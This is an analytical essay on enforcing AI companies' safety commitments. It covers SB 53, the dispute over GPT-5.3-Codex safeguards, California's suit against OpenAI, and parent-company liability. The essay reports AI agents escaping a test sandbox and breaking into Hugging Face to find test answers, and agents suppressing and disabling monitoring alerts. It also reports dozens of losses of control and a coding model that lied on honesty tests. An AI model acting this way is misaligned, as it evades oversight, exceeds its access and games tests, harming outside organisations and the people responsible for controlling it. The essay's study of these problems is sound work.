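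The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation, which the company denies. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that discovery, the stage of the lawsuit at which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. If the parties settle early, much of that account may never become public.

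Even honest managers may have incomplete records. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company should therefore keep a copy of its logs where neither the unit nor its models can alter them.

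An auditor checking a whole group has to sample every part of it. Suppose a company has eight divisions that each make five releases a year, and one division skips every safety review. Checking eight of the forty releases at random gives the auditor about a 69% chance of finding a skipped review, while checking one release from each division is certain to find one. If the division skips only one of its five reviews, either method has a 20% chance of finding it. Neither method can find a skipped review if the division leaves that release off the list, so the auditor should compile the list from billing or computing records that the division does not control.

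An audit is also easy to pass when the document it checks against sets low standards. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account from the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework because it designed the framework to be easy to satisfy. California's SB 53 doesn't require an audit, although the FRONTIER Act would. SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and disclose how far outsiders took part in evaluating each new model.

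### What developers must tell California

The quarterly summaries matter because they cover models that the public may never see. They are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff who need the information, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law. This secrecy is reasonable because a description of how a model evaded its monitors could help an attacker, but it also prevents employees and outside researchers from pointing out what a summary omits.

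SB 53 does not require a company to break down its risk summary by division. Suppose five divisions use a model for research, and one has switched off its monitoring. A summary that rates the company's overall risk as low could leave out that division and still contain no false statements. It might still break the law, because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements as well as false ones. The developer would have a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

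A unit could delay an incident report by disputing when the developer discovered the incident. The 15 days run from discovery, but SB 53 does not make clear whose knowledge counts. Courts ordinarily treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, so a developer would be unwise to start counting only when a division tells headquarters. But an affiliate is a separate legal person, so if a sister company that sells the model learns of an incident and does not tell the developer, the developer may be able to claim that it has not discovered the incident. A contract between them can address this by requiring the affiliate to pass on reports within a day.

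If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has a shorter deadline and must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office has to review only the developers' reports. Starting on 1 January 2027, it must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The reports may help lawmakers see whether incidents are becoming more common, but they will not identify the companies or divisions involved.

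Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years so the attorney general can seek it later.

### Which employees the law protects

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not silence or punish them for reporting a breach of SB 53's rules for developers or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and must report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and, oddly, the Office of Emergency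 Services are not on the list.

Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. This gives the board information that a division head cannot filter.

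A covered employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons.

A product engineer who notices that a colleague skipped a test is probably not a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still protects employees who report suspected violations of law. At a large frontier developer, skipping a step in the legally binding framework is such a violation, but skipping a step that appears only in a voluntary policy usually is not. The engineer therefore has much weaker protection for reporting a breach of a voluntary policy.

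The special rules also bind only frontier developers. If a sister company sells the model but hasn't trained any models itself, its employees have to rely on the general law. Contractors probably aren't covered by either set of rules, because both protect employees.

A company can offer its employees more than the law requires. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about a possible violation and promises to investigate. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. California nevertheless alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

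### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on its new model for writing software. The report described the model as the first that OpenAI was treating as High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project soon accused OpenAI of releasing the model without misalignment safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving its monitors or sabotaging research.

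For High cybersecurity capability, the framework requires safeguards that include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". It warns that a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine the company's oversight "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

The Midas Project reads the safeguards column literally, to mean that High cyber capability alone makes the safeguards mandatory. OpenAI says they are required only when the model also has long-range autonomy, which the company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In the system card, OpenAI admitted that its wording was "ambiguous" and promised to make its intended meaning clearer in future versions.

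| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High cyber capability and large-scale internal deployment | The same, plus long-range autonomy |
| Did it occur? | Yes, since OpenAI treated the model as High and appears to have used it widely | Unclear, since OpenAI had no robust test for autonomy |
| Required action | Misalignment safeguards that meet the High standard | The same |
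| Evidence of action | OpenAI conceded that its internal monitoring would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report | Needed only if the model had long-range autonomy |
| Result | Probable breach | The evidence does not settle it |

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The words about autonomy appear in the framework's explanation of the danger, not in its list of safeguards. The same row also requires security controls and protection against misuse, and OpenAI did not make those depend on autonomy.

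OpenAI's best argument is that the framework tells it to choose safeguards by first identifying how a particular deployment could cause harm. If misalignment is dangerous only in an autonomous model, a model without autonomy doesn't need the protection. But the framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. OpenAI would therefore have to support that claim in a safeguards report, instead of treating it as a reason not to write one.

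In practice, the two readings differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI classified the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that capability. For autonomy, it instead relied on the absence of evidence that the model had the capability, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

Other results in the system card are mixed. The model solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and US government testers saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

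A redraft should leave room for only one reading. This version adopts the Midas Project's:

> "OpenAI shall not give more than 100 employees access to a model that it treats as High in cybersecurity until the Safety Advisory Group has approved a report showing that the misalignment safeguards meet the High standard. This applies whether or not the model has long-range autonomy."

If OpenAI prefers its own meaning, it could replace the last sentence:

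> "This applies only if the model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI shall assume that it does unless the model scores below a published limit on a published test."

Both versions replace "large-scale" with a number. 100 is only an example, and a company that runs thousands of agents would also need a limit on agents.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by changing the clause before the release, as SB 53 permits. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

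### Whether the attorney general acted

In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the office had acted over GPT-5.3-Codex, although it may have opened a confidential inquiry.

California responded to the attack on Hugging Face by announcing a formal investigation in September and serving a subpoena soon afterwards, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and the creation of a public nuisance. Neither is a claim for a penalty under SB 53, and no court has yet ruled on either.

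The attack also weakened the defence OpenAI had used in February. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, noted that the models involved reportedly worked independently for days, which would seem to count as long-range autonomy. If so, those models required misalignment safeguards under both readings. According to KPBS, OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

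Some experts went further and said the models had reached the framework's Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. One route to that level requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the models had probably reached the Critical level, but accepted that this wording was open to dispute. The other route requires only that a model, given a general goal, carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish on a well-defended target. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the standard.

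A similar dispute today might not be about a binding promise at all, given how little the Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use.

### What two studies of company promises measured

Outsiders have also tried to judge many companies at once. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 companies that had signed up to eight voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its model to find weaknesses, and answered them from documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

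The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them scored zero. The paper gives two averages for that commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only the first fits the scores it reports for individual companies.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with good but secret security would score badly. Other scores are too generous. The average score for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92.2%, partly because companies that make no such models received the points automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta's work with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the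 detection of some child abuse.

In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk management, scored the promises in twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The criteria came largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

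Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 54%, so companies could make up much of their shortfall without inventing new methods. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could check whether a division had followed the rules.

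These scores measure what a framework contains, not whether its procedures are good or whether anyone follows them. The criteria are also deliberately ambitious for a young industry. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%.

Neither study can show whether every division complied, because both score public documents at company level. Wang and colleagues also looked mainly at each company's flagship model for questions about a particular model, so they could have missed a smaller model from another division. Suppose a company publishes a policy that all eight of its divisions must test their models, along with good results for its flagship. It would receive the same scores whether all eight divisions followed the policy or only one did.

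### Signs of trouble

A missing report is the easiest sign of a broken commitment for an outsider to notice. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for test results, although its framework promised to share those results. A company may have run the tests without publishing the results, but it should then be able to produce dated results quickly.

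A unit can also avoid a new evaluation by presenting a new model as a version of an old one. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for an evaluation after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about one, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. An investigator inside the company could settle this by comparing the identifiers of the model weights.

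Companies have good reasons to revise their frameworks, so a late change is only weak evidence of a breach. It deserves attention if the first model to benefit from it was already awaiting release. For example, OpenAI published its narrower reading of the cybersecurity clause in the same document that announced the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the core promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to pause development. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but such pressure is a reason to have someone outside the product division decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

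Exceptions for one product or unit are harder to see from outside. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding models often do.

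A company can make such exceptions visible by recording who asked for each one, who approved it, why, and when it expires. The board should see the totals for each unit. If one of eight divisions has received nine of the company's twelve exceptions, the auditor should audit that division first.

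## Legal penalties and who in the group pays them

An enforcer who can prove that a subunit broke a safety commitment still has to decide which law to use, which company in the group to sue and what remedy to seek. The law with the highest penalty may not cover the breach, and the company that committed the breach may have little money.

| Law | What breaches it | Who can seek a penalty | Maximum |
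|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Breaking the developer's own framework, missing or false statements, unreported incidents | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | The attorney general and some local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually nothing for a first breach; about $53,000 for each violation of an earlier order |
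| EU AI Act, model providers | Breaking a provider's duties or obstructing the Commission | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These laws punish a company for breaking a voluntary promise only if the enforcer shows that the promise misled people, or that a statute or an earlier order made it binding.

### What SB 53 can punish

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, penalizes a large frontier developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. The amount of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

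The law doesn't define what counts as a single violation. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog, had accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control. For a developer that released two models and left out two required assessments for each, the maximum penalty would be $2 million if a court counted each release as a violation and $4 million if it counted each missing assessment.

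Either sum is small for a frontier developer. The unit in the first section's example gains $30 million by skipping a safeguard and has a 30% chance of being caught, so a $1 million penalty costs it $300,000 on average. The court would have to find 100 violations before the penalty deterred the unit. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $3 million for a repeated violation, which would raise the average cost to at most $900,000.

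SB 53 also sets no penalty for frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold, although they must publish transparency reports and report incidents. The Unfair Competition Law may still allow a penalty, because it treats a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. A small laboratory that published no transparency report could then owe $2,500.

The biggest weakness of California's SB 53 in 2026 was its narrow coverage. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) explains that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. When OpenAI's models attacked another company, California turned to older, more general laws.

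### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the test and had accessed five customer datasets.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November in the San Francisco Superior Court. It first claims, under the Unfair Competition Law, that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm or danger to a whole community. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the damage unsafe tests could cause to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs their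 benefit to society.

The California Attorney General's Office also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state can win the first claim even if those policies are not legally binding, by showing that OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards were likely to deceive people. The Unfair Competition Law can therefore apply to a voluntary commitment that SB 53 does not cover.

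| Issue | What California alleges | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| The escape | It was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment | Its models bypassed the isolation controls; it has since strengthened them |
| Warning signs | OpenAI ignored or missed them for weeks | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face |
| Other incidents | OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to the state but disclosed only 27 publicly | It has found no other incident as severe |
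| The investigation | OpenAI supplied little beyond public information and redacted messages | It has briefed the state several times and has not stonewalled |

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Other laboratories have disclosed similar incidents, which could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, or help California argue that the danger was well known. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*).

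By early December 2026, no court had decided whether OpenAI had broken the law.

### Eighty violations or 17,000

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant per proven violation, so the penalty depends mostly on what counts as a violation. The figure of 17,000 in the table comes from Hugging Face's interim technical report, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues cited in a letter to OpenAI. The number of customers is invented.

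| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty for one defendant | Penalty for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| An agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| An action during the attack | 17,000 | $42.5 million | $85 million |
| A customer whom OpenAI misled | 1 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

California courts have no single rule for counting violations. In a 1973 case against a company accused of lying to people while selling encyclopaedias door to door, the state's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard the lies. In a 2022 case about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic implants, an appeals court approved counting individual deceptive communications, such as brochures and product instructions. The company had to pay about $302 million, or $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

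These cases suggest that California is more likely to win a large penalty if it counts misleading statements, or the people who received them, rather than the agents' actions. Counting actions would be odd, because a clumsy attack that took 17,000 steps would bring a far larger penalty than a skilful one that did the same damage in 50. But OpenAI could answer that few customers read its safety documents, whereas everyone the encyclopaedia seller visited heard the pitch.

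The $2,500 is also a maximum. The judge must consider how serious, persistent and deliberate the misconduct was, and how much money the defendant has. Even $85 million would be less than 0.02% of OpenAI's value of about $500 billion at its restructuring. California law does at least bar the company from using insurance to cover penalties in unfair competition cases that the attorney general brings.

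Other states have similar laws with different penalties. Florida's suit over ChatGPT seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. That suit, like those of several other states, concerns harm to users, not the attack on Hugging Face.

### The FTC and broken promises

The FTC can act when a company breaks a public promise. It has to show that the statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. This is easier to show for a promise such as "we do not sell your data" than for a promise to test unreleased models in a secure environment, because a company could argue that customers choose a chatbot for its price and quality. Evidence that business customers asked about security before signing would help the FTC show that the testing promise was material.

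The agency can also challenge a practice as unfair without proving a broken promise. It must then show that the practice caused substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits did not outweigh it.

A first breach usually leads to an order to stop, which often also requires outside audits for 20 years. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use its main power to sue in federal court to recover money for consumers, though it can still seek such money by a slower route in some cases. A company that later breaks the order can owe about $53,000 per violation. Each day of a continuing failure to obey counts as a separate violation, so a hundred days could cost about $5.3 million.

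The FTC has authority over companies that operate for their own or their members' profit. That plainly covers OpenAI Group, but OpenAI's nonprofit could argue that the FTC has no authority over it. After the Hugging Face attack, the FTC opened an investigation of the whole industry, which Myrow says could take years.

### Google's cookies in Safari

Google's 2012 settlement shows how one product can put a whole company in breach of an order that arose from another. In 2010, Google launched Buzz, a social network attached to its email service, and the FTC accused the company of using people's email data in ways that broke its privacy promises. Google settled in 2011 by accepting an order that prohibited it from misrepresenting its privacy practices. The order applied to the whole company and all its products.

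Google's advertising business then broke it, according to the FTC. By default, Apple's Safari browser blocked most tracking cookies, which are small files that let advertisers follow people between websites. Google told Safari users that this setting would keep them out of its ad tracking. But for several months in 2011 and 2012, Google used an exception in Safari to place a temporary cookie, which caused the browser to accept the tracking cookies too.

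The FTC also charged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with a voluntary code of conduct for online advertisers. Because of the 2011 order, a false statement about a voluntary code could now lead to a penalty.

Google agreed to disable the cookies and pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty the FTC had obtained for breach of one of its orders. It did not admit liability, and one of the five commissioners voted against the settlement for that reason. Google said the statement to Safari users was on a 2009 help page, written before Apple changed how the browser handled cookies. If so, the deception may have been unintended. One team could have made the promise, and another could have later changed a product without checking what had been promised. A company under an order therefore needs a central list of its public promises and someone to check each product change against it.

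Google's $22.5 million penalty was small, equal to a little over five hours of its revenue. At the then-maximum of $16,000 per violation, it covered about 1,400 violations, although Safari had many millions of users. In 2019, by contrast, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for breaking an earlier privacy order. A new order also required privacy reviews at Instagram and WhatsApp.

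An order of this kind solves much of the problem of a company with several divisions, because management can no longer say that the promise belonged to another product team. But the company pays a penalty only for a second breach, after the first has led to the order. This works poorly for a danger that might cause the most harm the first time.

### Choosing the defendant

Enforcers have tended to start by covering a broad set of entities. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) sent a subpoena that defines "OpenAI" as six named entities plus their parents, subsidiaries and affiliates. The six include both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI, Inc., although the Florida Attorney General describes OpenAI, Inc. as the Foundation's former name. OpenAI Group PBC is not among the six, but the definition covers it as an affiliate. Precision matters less in a subpoena, which is used to gather information,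 than in a lawsuit, which must name a responsible defendant.

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and left room to add up to 100 defendants it may identify later. Florida sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally. An executive can be liable for deception he took part in or directed. Suing him affects the person who made the decision, which fining the company may not do.

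In the introduction to its complaint, California calls the two defendants "OpenAI" and accuses them together. To collect a penalty from each, the state will have to explain why each is responsible. In *Emery v. Visa* (2002), a California appeals court refused to hold Visa responsible under the Unfair Competition Law for merchants who put its logo on illegal lottery advertisements, because Visa had not taken part in the advertising and did not control it.

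The Foundation is much closer to the events than Visa was. Under the restructuring terms described earlier, its Safety and Security Committee oversees model development and can require safeguards. The Foundation also makes its own public statements. PPC Land reports that Florida's complaint describes it as the publisher of the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour. If a Foundation statement about safety was misleading, the state would not need to argue that a parent is liable for its subsidiary. If the Foundation only failed to stop a test, its lawyers can argue that having the power to intervene is different from taking part.

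California still has good reasons to include the Foundation. A court order binding both bodies would require the Foundation to use its control over the company, and the company could not blame its parent for a refusal. A large penalty on the Foundation would make less sense, because the money would come out of its charitable work, which the same attorney general is supposed to protect. The Foundation already bears part of any penalty on the company through its 26% stake, so its indirect share of a $42.5 million penalty would be about $11 million.

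### When a parent pays for its subsidiary

A court that pierces the corporate veil makes the parent pay the subsidiary's debts. In most American states, a court can do this only if the parent and subsidiary did not really operate as separate companies and treating them as separate would produce fraud or injustice. Mixed bank accounts, missing board meetings and a subsidiary with far too little money for its business all help to show that the companies were not really separate. Ownership alone is not enough, and neither is a shared name or shared directors. A parent would usually not have to pay the debts of a laboratory that had its own board, its own accounts and adequate funds.

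A parent that participates directly in a subsidiary's operations is liable for its own acts. In *Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court asked whether the parent had managed or directed operations specifically related to pollution at its subsidiary's chemical plant. The Court presumed that a person who was an officer of both companies acted for the subsidiary when running the plant. But the parent's environmental official held no post at the subsidiary, so the Court sent the case back to have that official's role examined more closely. The trial court later decided that this role was not enough to make the parent liable.

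Applied to a laboratory, this test would still let a parent read safety reports and approve the budget, but other conduct could make it liable:

- A parent whose own security chief designs the test environment and tells the laboratory to use it is participating. It could be liable if the environment fails.
- A parent that orders the laboratory to skip a test so that a product can launch is participating too, and has a much worse case to defend.

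*Bestfoods* interprets a pollution statute, so a court in an AI case could adapt its test. To be liable, the parent company would also need to have broken some duty. SB 53 puts the framework duty on the developer, so a parent that caused the breach might be liable for negligence or unfair competition but owe nothing under SB 53.

### Vedanta, Okpabi and group-wide policies

Under English law, a parent company can also owe a duty of care directly to people its subsidiary harms, and a group-wide safety policy can help create that duty.

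In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued the British mining company Vedanta and its Zambian subsidiary, saying that a copper mine had polluted their water. Vedanta had publicly taken responsibility for environmental standards across the group and described training and monitoring to implement them. The UK Supreme Court held that this gave the villagers an arguable case against the parent. It added that a parent could be liable if it publicly claimed to supervise its subsidiaries but didn't, because failing to do so might amount to abandoning a responsibility it had accepted.

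In *Okpabi v. Royal Dutch Shell* (2021), Nigerian communities sued over leaks from a subsidiary's oil pipelines. A lower court had thought that mandatory group policies could not by themselves create a duty. The Supreme Court disagreed and let the claim proceed. It discussed four ways in which a duty might arise, without treating the list as complete:

1. The parent takes over the relevant activity, or manages it jointly with the subsidiary.
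2. It gives the subsidiary defective advice or a defective safety policy.
3. It takes active steps to make the subsidiary follow the policy.
4. It tells the public that it supervises the subsidiary, whether or not it does.

Both rulings decided only that English courts could hear the claims, not whether the parent had been careless. Vedanta later settled without admitting liability. But an English parent had already lost such a case at trial, and the Court of Appeal upheld that result in *Chandler v. Cape* (2012). It confirmed that the parent owed compensation to a subsidiary's former employee who had developed asbestosis, because the parent knew more about the danger and had involved itself in the subsidiary's health and safety.

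An AI group that announces "all our laboratories follow this framework" closely fits the fourth route. If one laboratory ignores the framework and its model shuts down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the parent company in England for failing to supervise. The hospital would have to prove that the parent was careless and that better supervision would have prevented the harm. These cases do not bind American courts, which have generally given parent companies more protection.

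### Does liability discourage safety policies?

A cautious lawyer might tell the parent to write no policy at all. Whether that advice is good depends on how much the policy reduces the risk.

Suppose an accident at a laboratory would cause $3 billion of harm. It would wipe out the laboratory, worth $1 billion to its parent, and leave $2 billion for which victims might sue the parent. Without a group policy there is a 1% chance of an accident and, if one happens, a 10% chance that the parent has to pay. Its expected loss is

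1% × ($1 billion + 10% × $2 billion) = $12 million.

With a policy, suppose the chance that the parent has to pay rises to 60%. If the policy halves the risk of an accident, the expected loss is

0.5% × ($1 billion + 60% × $2 billion) = $11 million.

The parent is slightly better off with the policy, before counting the policy's cost. If the policy only reduces the risk to 0.8%, the parent's expected loss rises to $17.6 million, so it would prefer no policy, even though the weaker policy still cuts the expected harm from $30 million to $24 million. In this example, the parent gains only if the policy removes at least 45% of the risk, and it would have even less reason to adopt one if the laboratory were worth less.

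*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Pat Akey and Ian Appel, 2021) compared industrial plants before and after *Bestfoods*, which strengthened parent companies' protection from liability in some parts of the United States more than in others. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%. The increase seemed to come from lower spending on pollution control rather than higher production. A rule that shields distant parents may therefore lead to less safety spending, as well as fewer policies.

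The better solution is a statute that requires every large group to have a safety policy and supervise its laboratories, so that a parent cannot reduce its liability by doing neither. Legislators could also give a parent a defence if it had followed an adequate policy with reasonable care. SB 53 does only part of this, since it requires a framework from the developer but not from its parent.

### Whose turnover counts in Europe

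The AI Act allows the Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model that deliberately or negligently breaks its duties. The limit in Article 101 is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting the fine, the Commission must take account of commitments the provider has made, including under a code of practice.

When a fine is a percentage of turnover, its size depends on whether the turnover counted is the provider's or the whole group's. For example, the provider might be a subsidiary with turnover of €200 million in a group with turnover of €300 billion.

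| Turnover that counts | 3% | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary, €200 million | €6 million | €15 million, because the fixed sum is higher |
| Group, €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion |

The maximum fine is 600 times higher if the whole group's turnover counts. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar question under the EU's data protection regulation in *ILVA* (2025). ILVA, a Danish furniture chain, had kept data on at least 350,000 former customers for too long. Prosecutors wanted a fine of 1.5 million kroner, about €200,000, based partly on the turnover of the group that owned the chain. The first court considered only ILVA's own turnover and fined it 100,000 kroner.

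The Court of Justice held that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole "undertaking", a competition-law term for an economic unit that can include several companies. The actual fine must also be proportionate and reflect the unit's real economic capacity. At the regulation's higher rate of 4%, the group's turnover of about €880 million gives a maximum of €35 million. Based on ILVA's turnover alone, the maximum would have been the fixed alternative of €20 million. Both figures were far above the fine that prosecutors wanted, so the ruling on economic capacity mattered more to ILVA than the ruling on the maximum.

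It is uncertain whether the same reasoning applies to Article 101. The data protection regulation bases its limit on the turnover of an "undertaking", and its preamble refers to the competition-law meaning. The AI Act uses "undertaking" in Article 99, which covers fines by national authorities, but its preamble has no similar explanation. For its limit, Article 101 refers to providers and "their" turnover rather than to undertakings, and a provider is a single person or body.

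A provider could argue that the legislators chose different words deliberately, and that courts should not enlarge a penalty by analogy. The Commission could reply that Article 101 requires fines to be dissuasive, and that a fine capped at €15 million would not deter a group with €300 billion in turnover. *ILVA* gives the Commission a good argument for using group turnover under Article 99, but its case is weaker under Article 101, where the Court of Justice has not decided the point.

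The Commission may be able to avoid the dispute by fining a different company. A parent that sells a commissioned model under its own name may itself be the provider, regardless of how the group's documents assign that role, and its own turnover would then count in calculating the fine.

*ILVA* concerns the size of a fine on the subsidiary but does not make the parent pay it, which matters for collection. A €200 million subsidiary could not pay €9 billion by itself. The parent might pay to keep its access to the European market, or let the subsidiary go bankrupt. In competition cases, the Commission can make a parent jointly liable if it had decisive influence over the subsidiary, but the AI Act has no express rule like this.

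### Fines, injunctions and disgorgement

Besides penalties, California is seeking orders to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance, restitution of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly, and disgorgement (giving up profits from those practices), according to Xinhua. The broadcaster NPR reported that the state also wants damages, but the complaint's title lists only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief.

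**Disgorgement** deters poorly when enforcers miss most breaches. The unit in the earlier example gains $40 million by skipping a safeguard and bears $10 million of the expected harm. If it has to return the $40 million 30% of the time, it loses another $12 million on average and is still $18 million ahead. Disgorgement alone would deter it only if enforcers caught at least 75% of breaches. The gain can also be hard to prove. An internal test earns no revenue, so California would have to show that misleading safety claims won customers, or perhaps that OpenAI profited by spending too little on safeguards.

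**An injunction** can change the conduct itself, and its value does not depend on how the court counts past violations. Stanford professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to improve its monitoring of AI agents and add other safeguards. The order could name both the company and the Foundation, and an independent monitor could report to the court.

Such an order is hard to write. An order to "test safely" is too vague to enforce, while one that specifies today's security settings may be useless for next year's models. The fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August asked it to stop prompting its models to pursue advanced attacks in internal evaluations until it could show that it had the tests under control. But developers use such tests to discover what a model can do before they release it, so a ban on them could backfire. An order that allowed the tests only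 in an environment that an outside expert had approved would keep more of their benefit than a ban.

A court must also be able to enforce the injunction. California law sets a civil penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation, and each day of continuing conduct counts as a separate violation, so 100 days would cost up to $600,000. Contempt is the more serious threat, because a judge can use it to punish executives who know of the order and disobey it.

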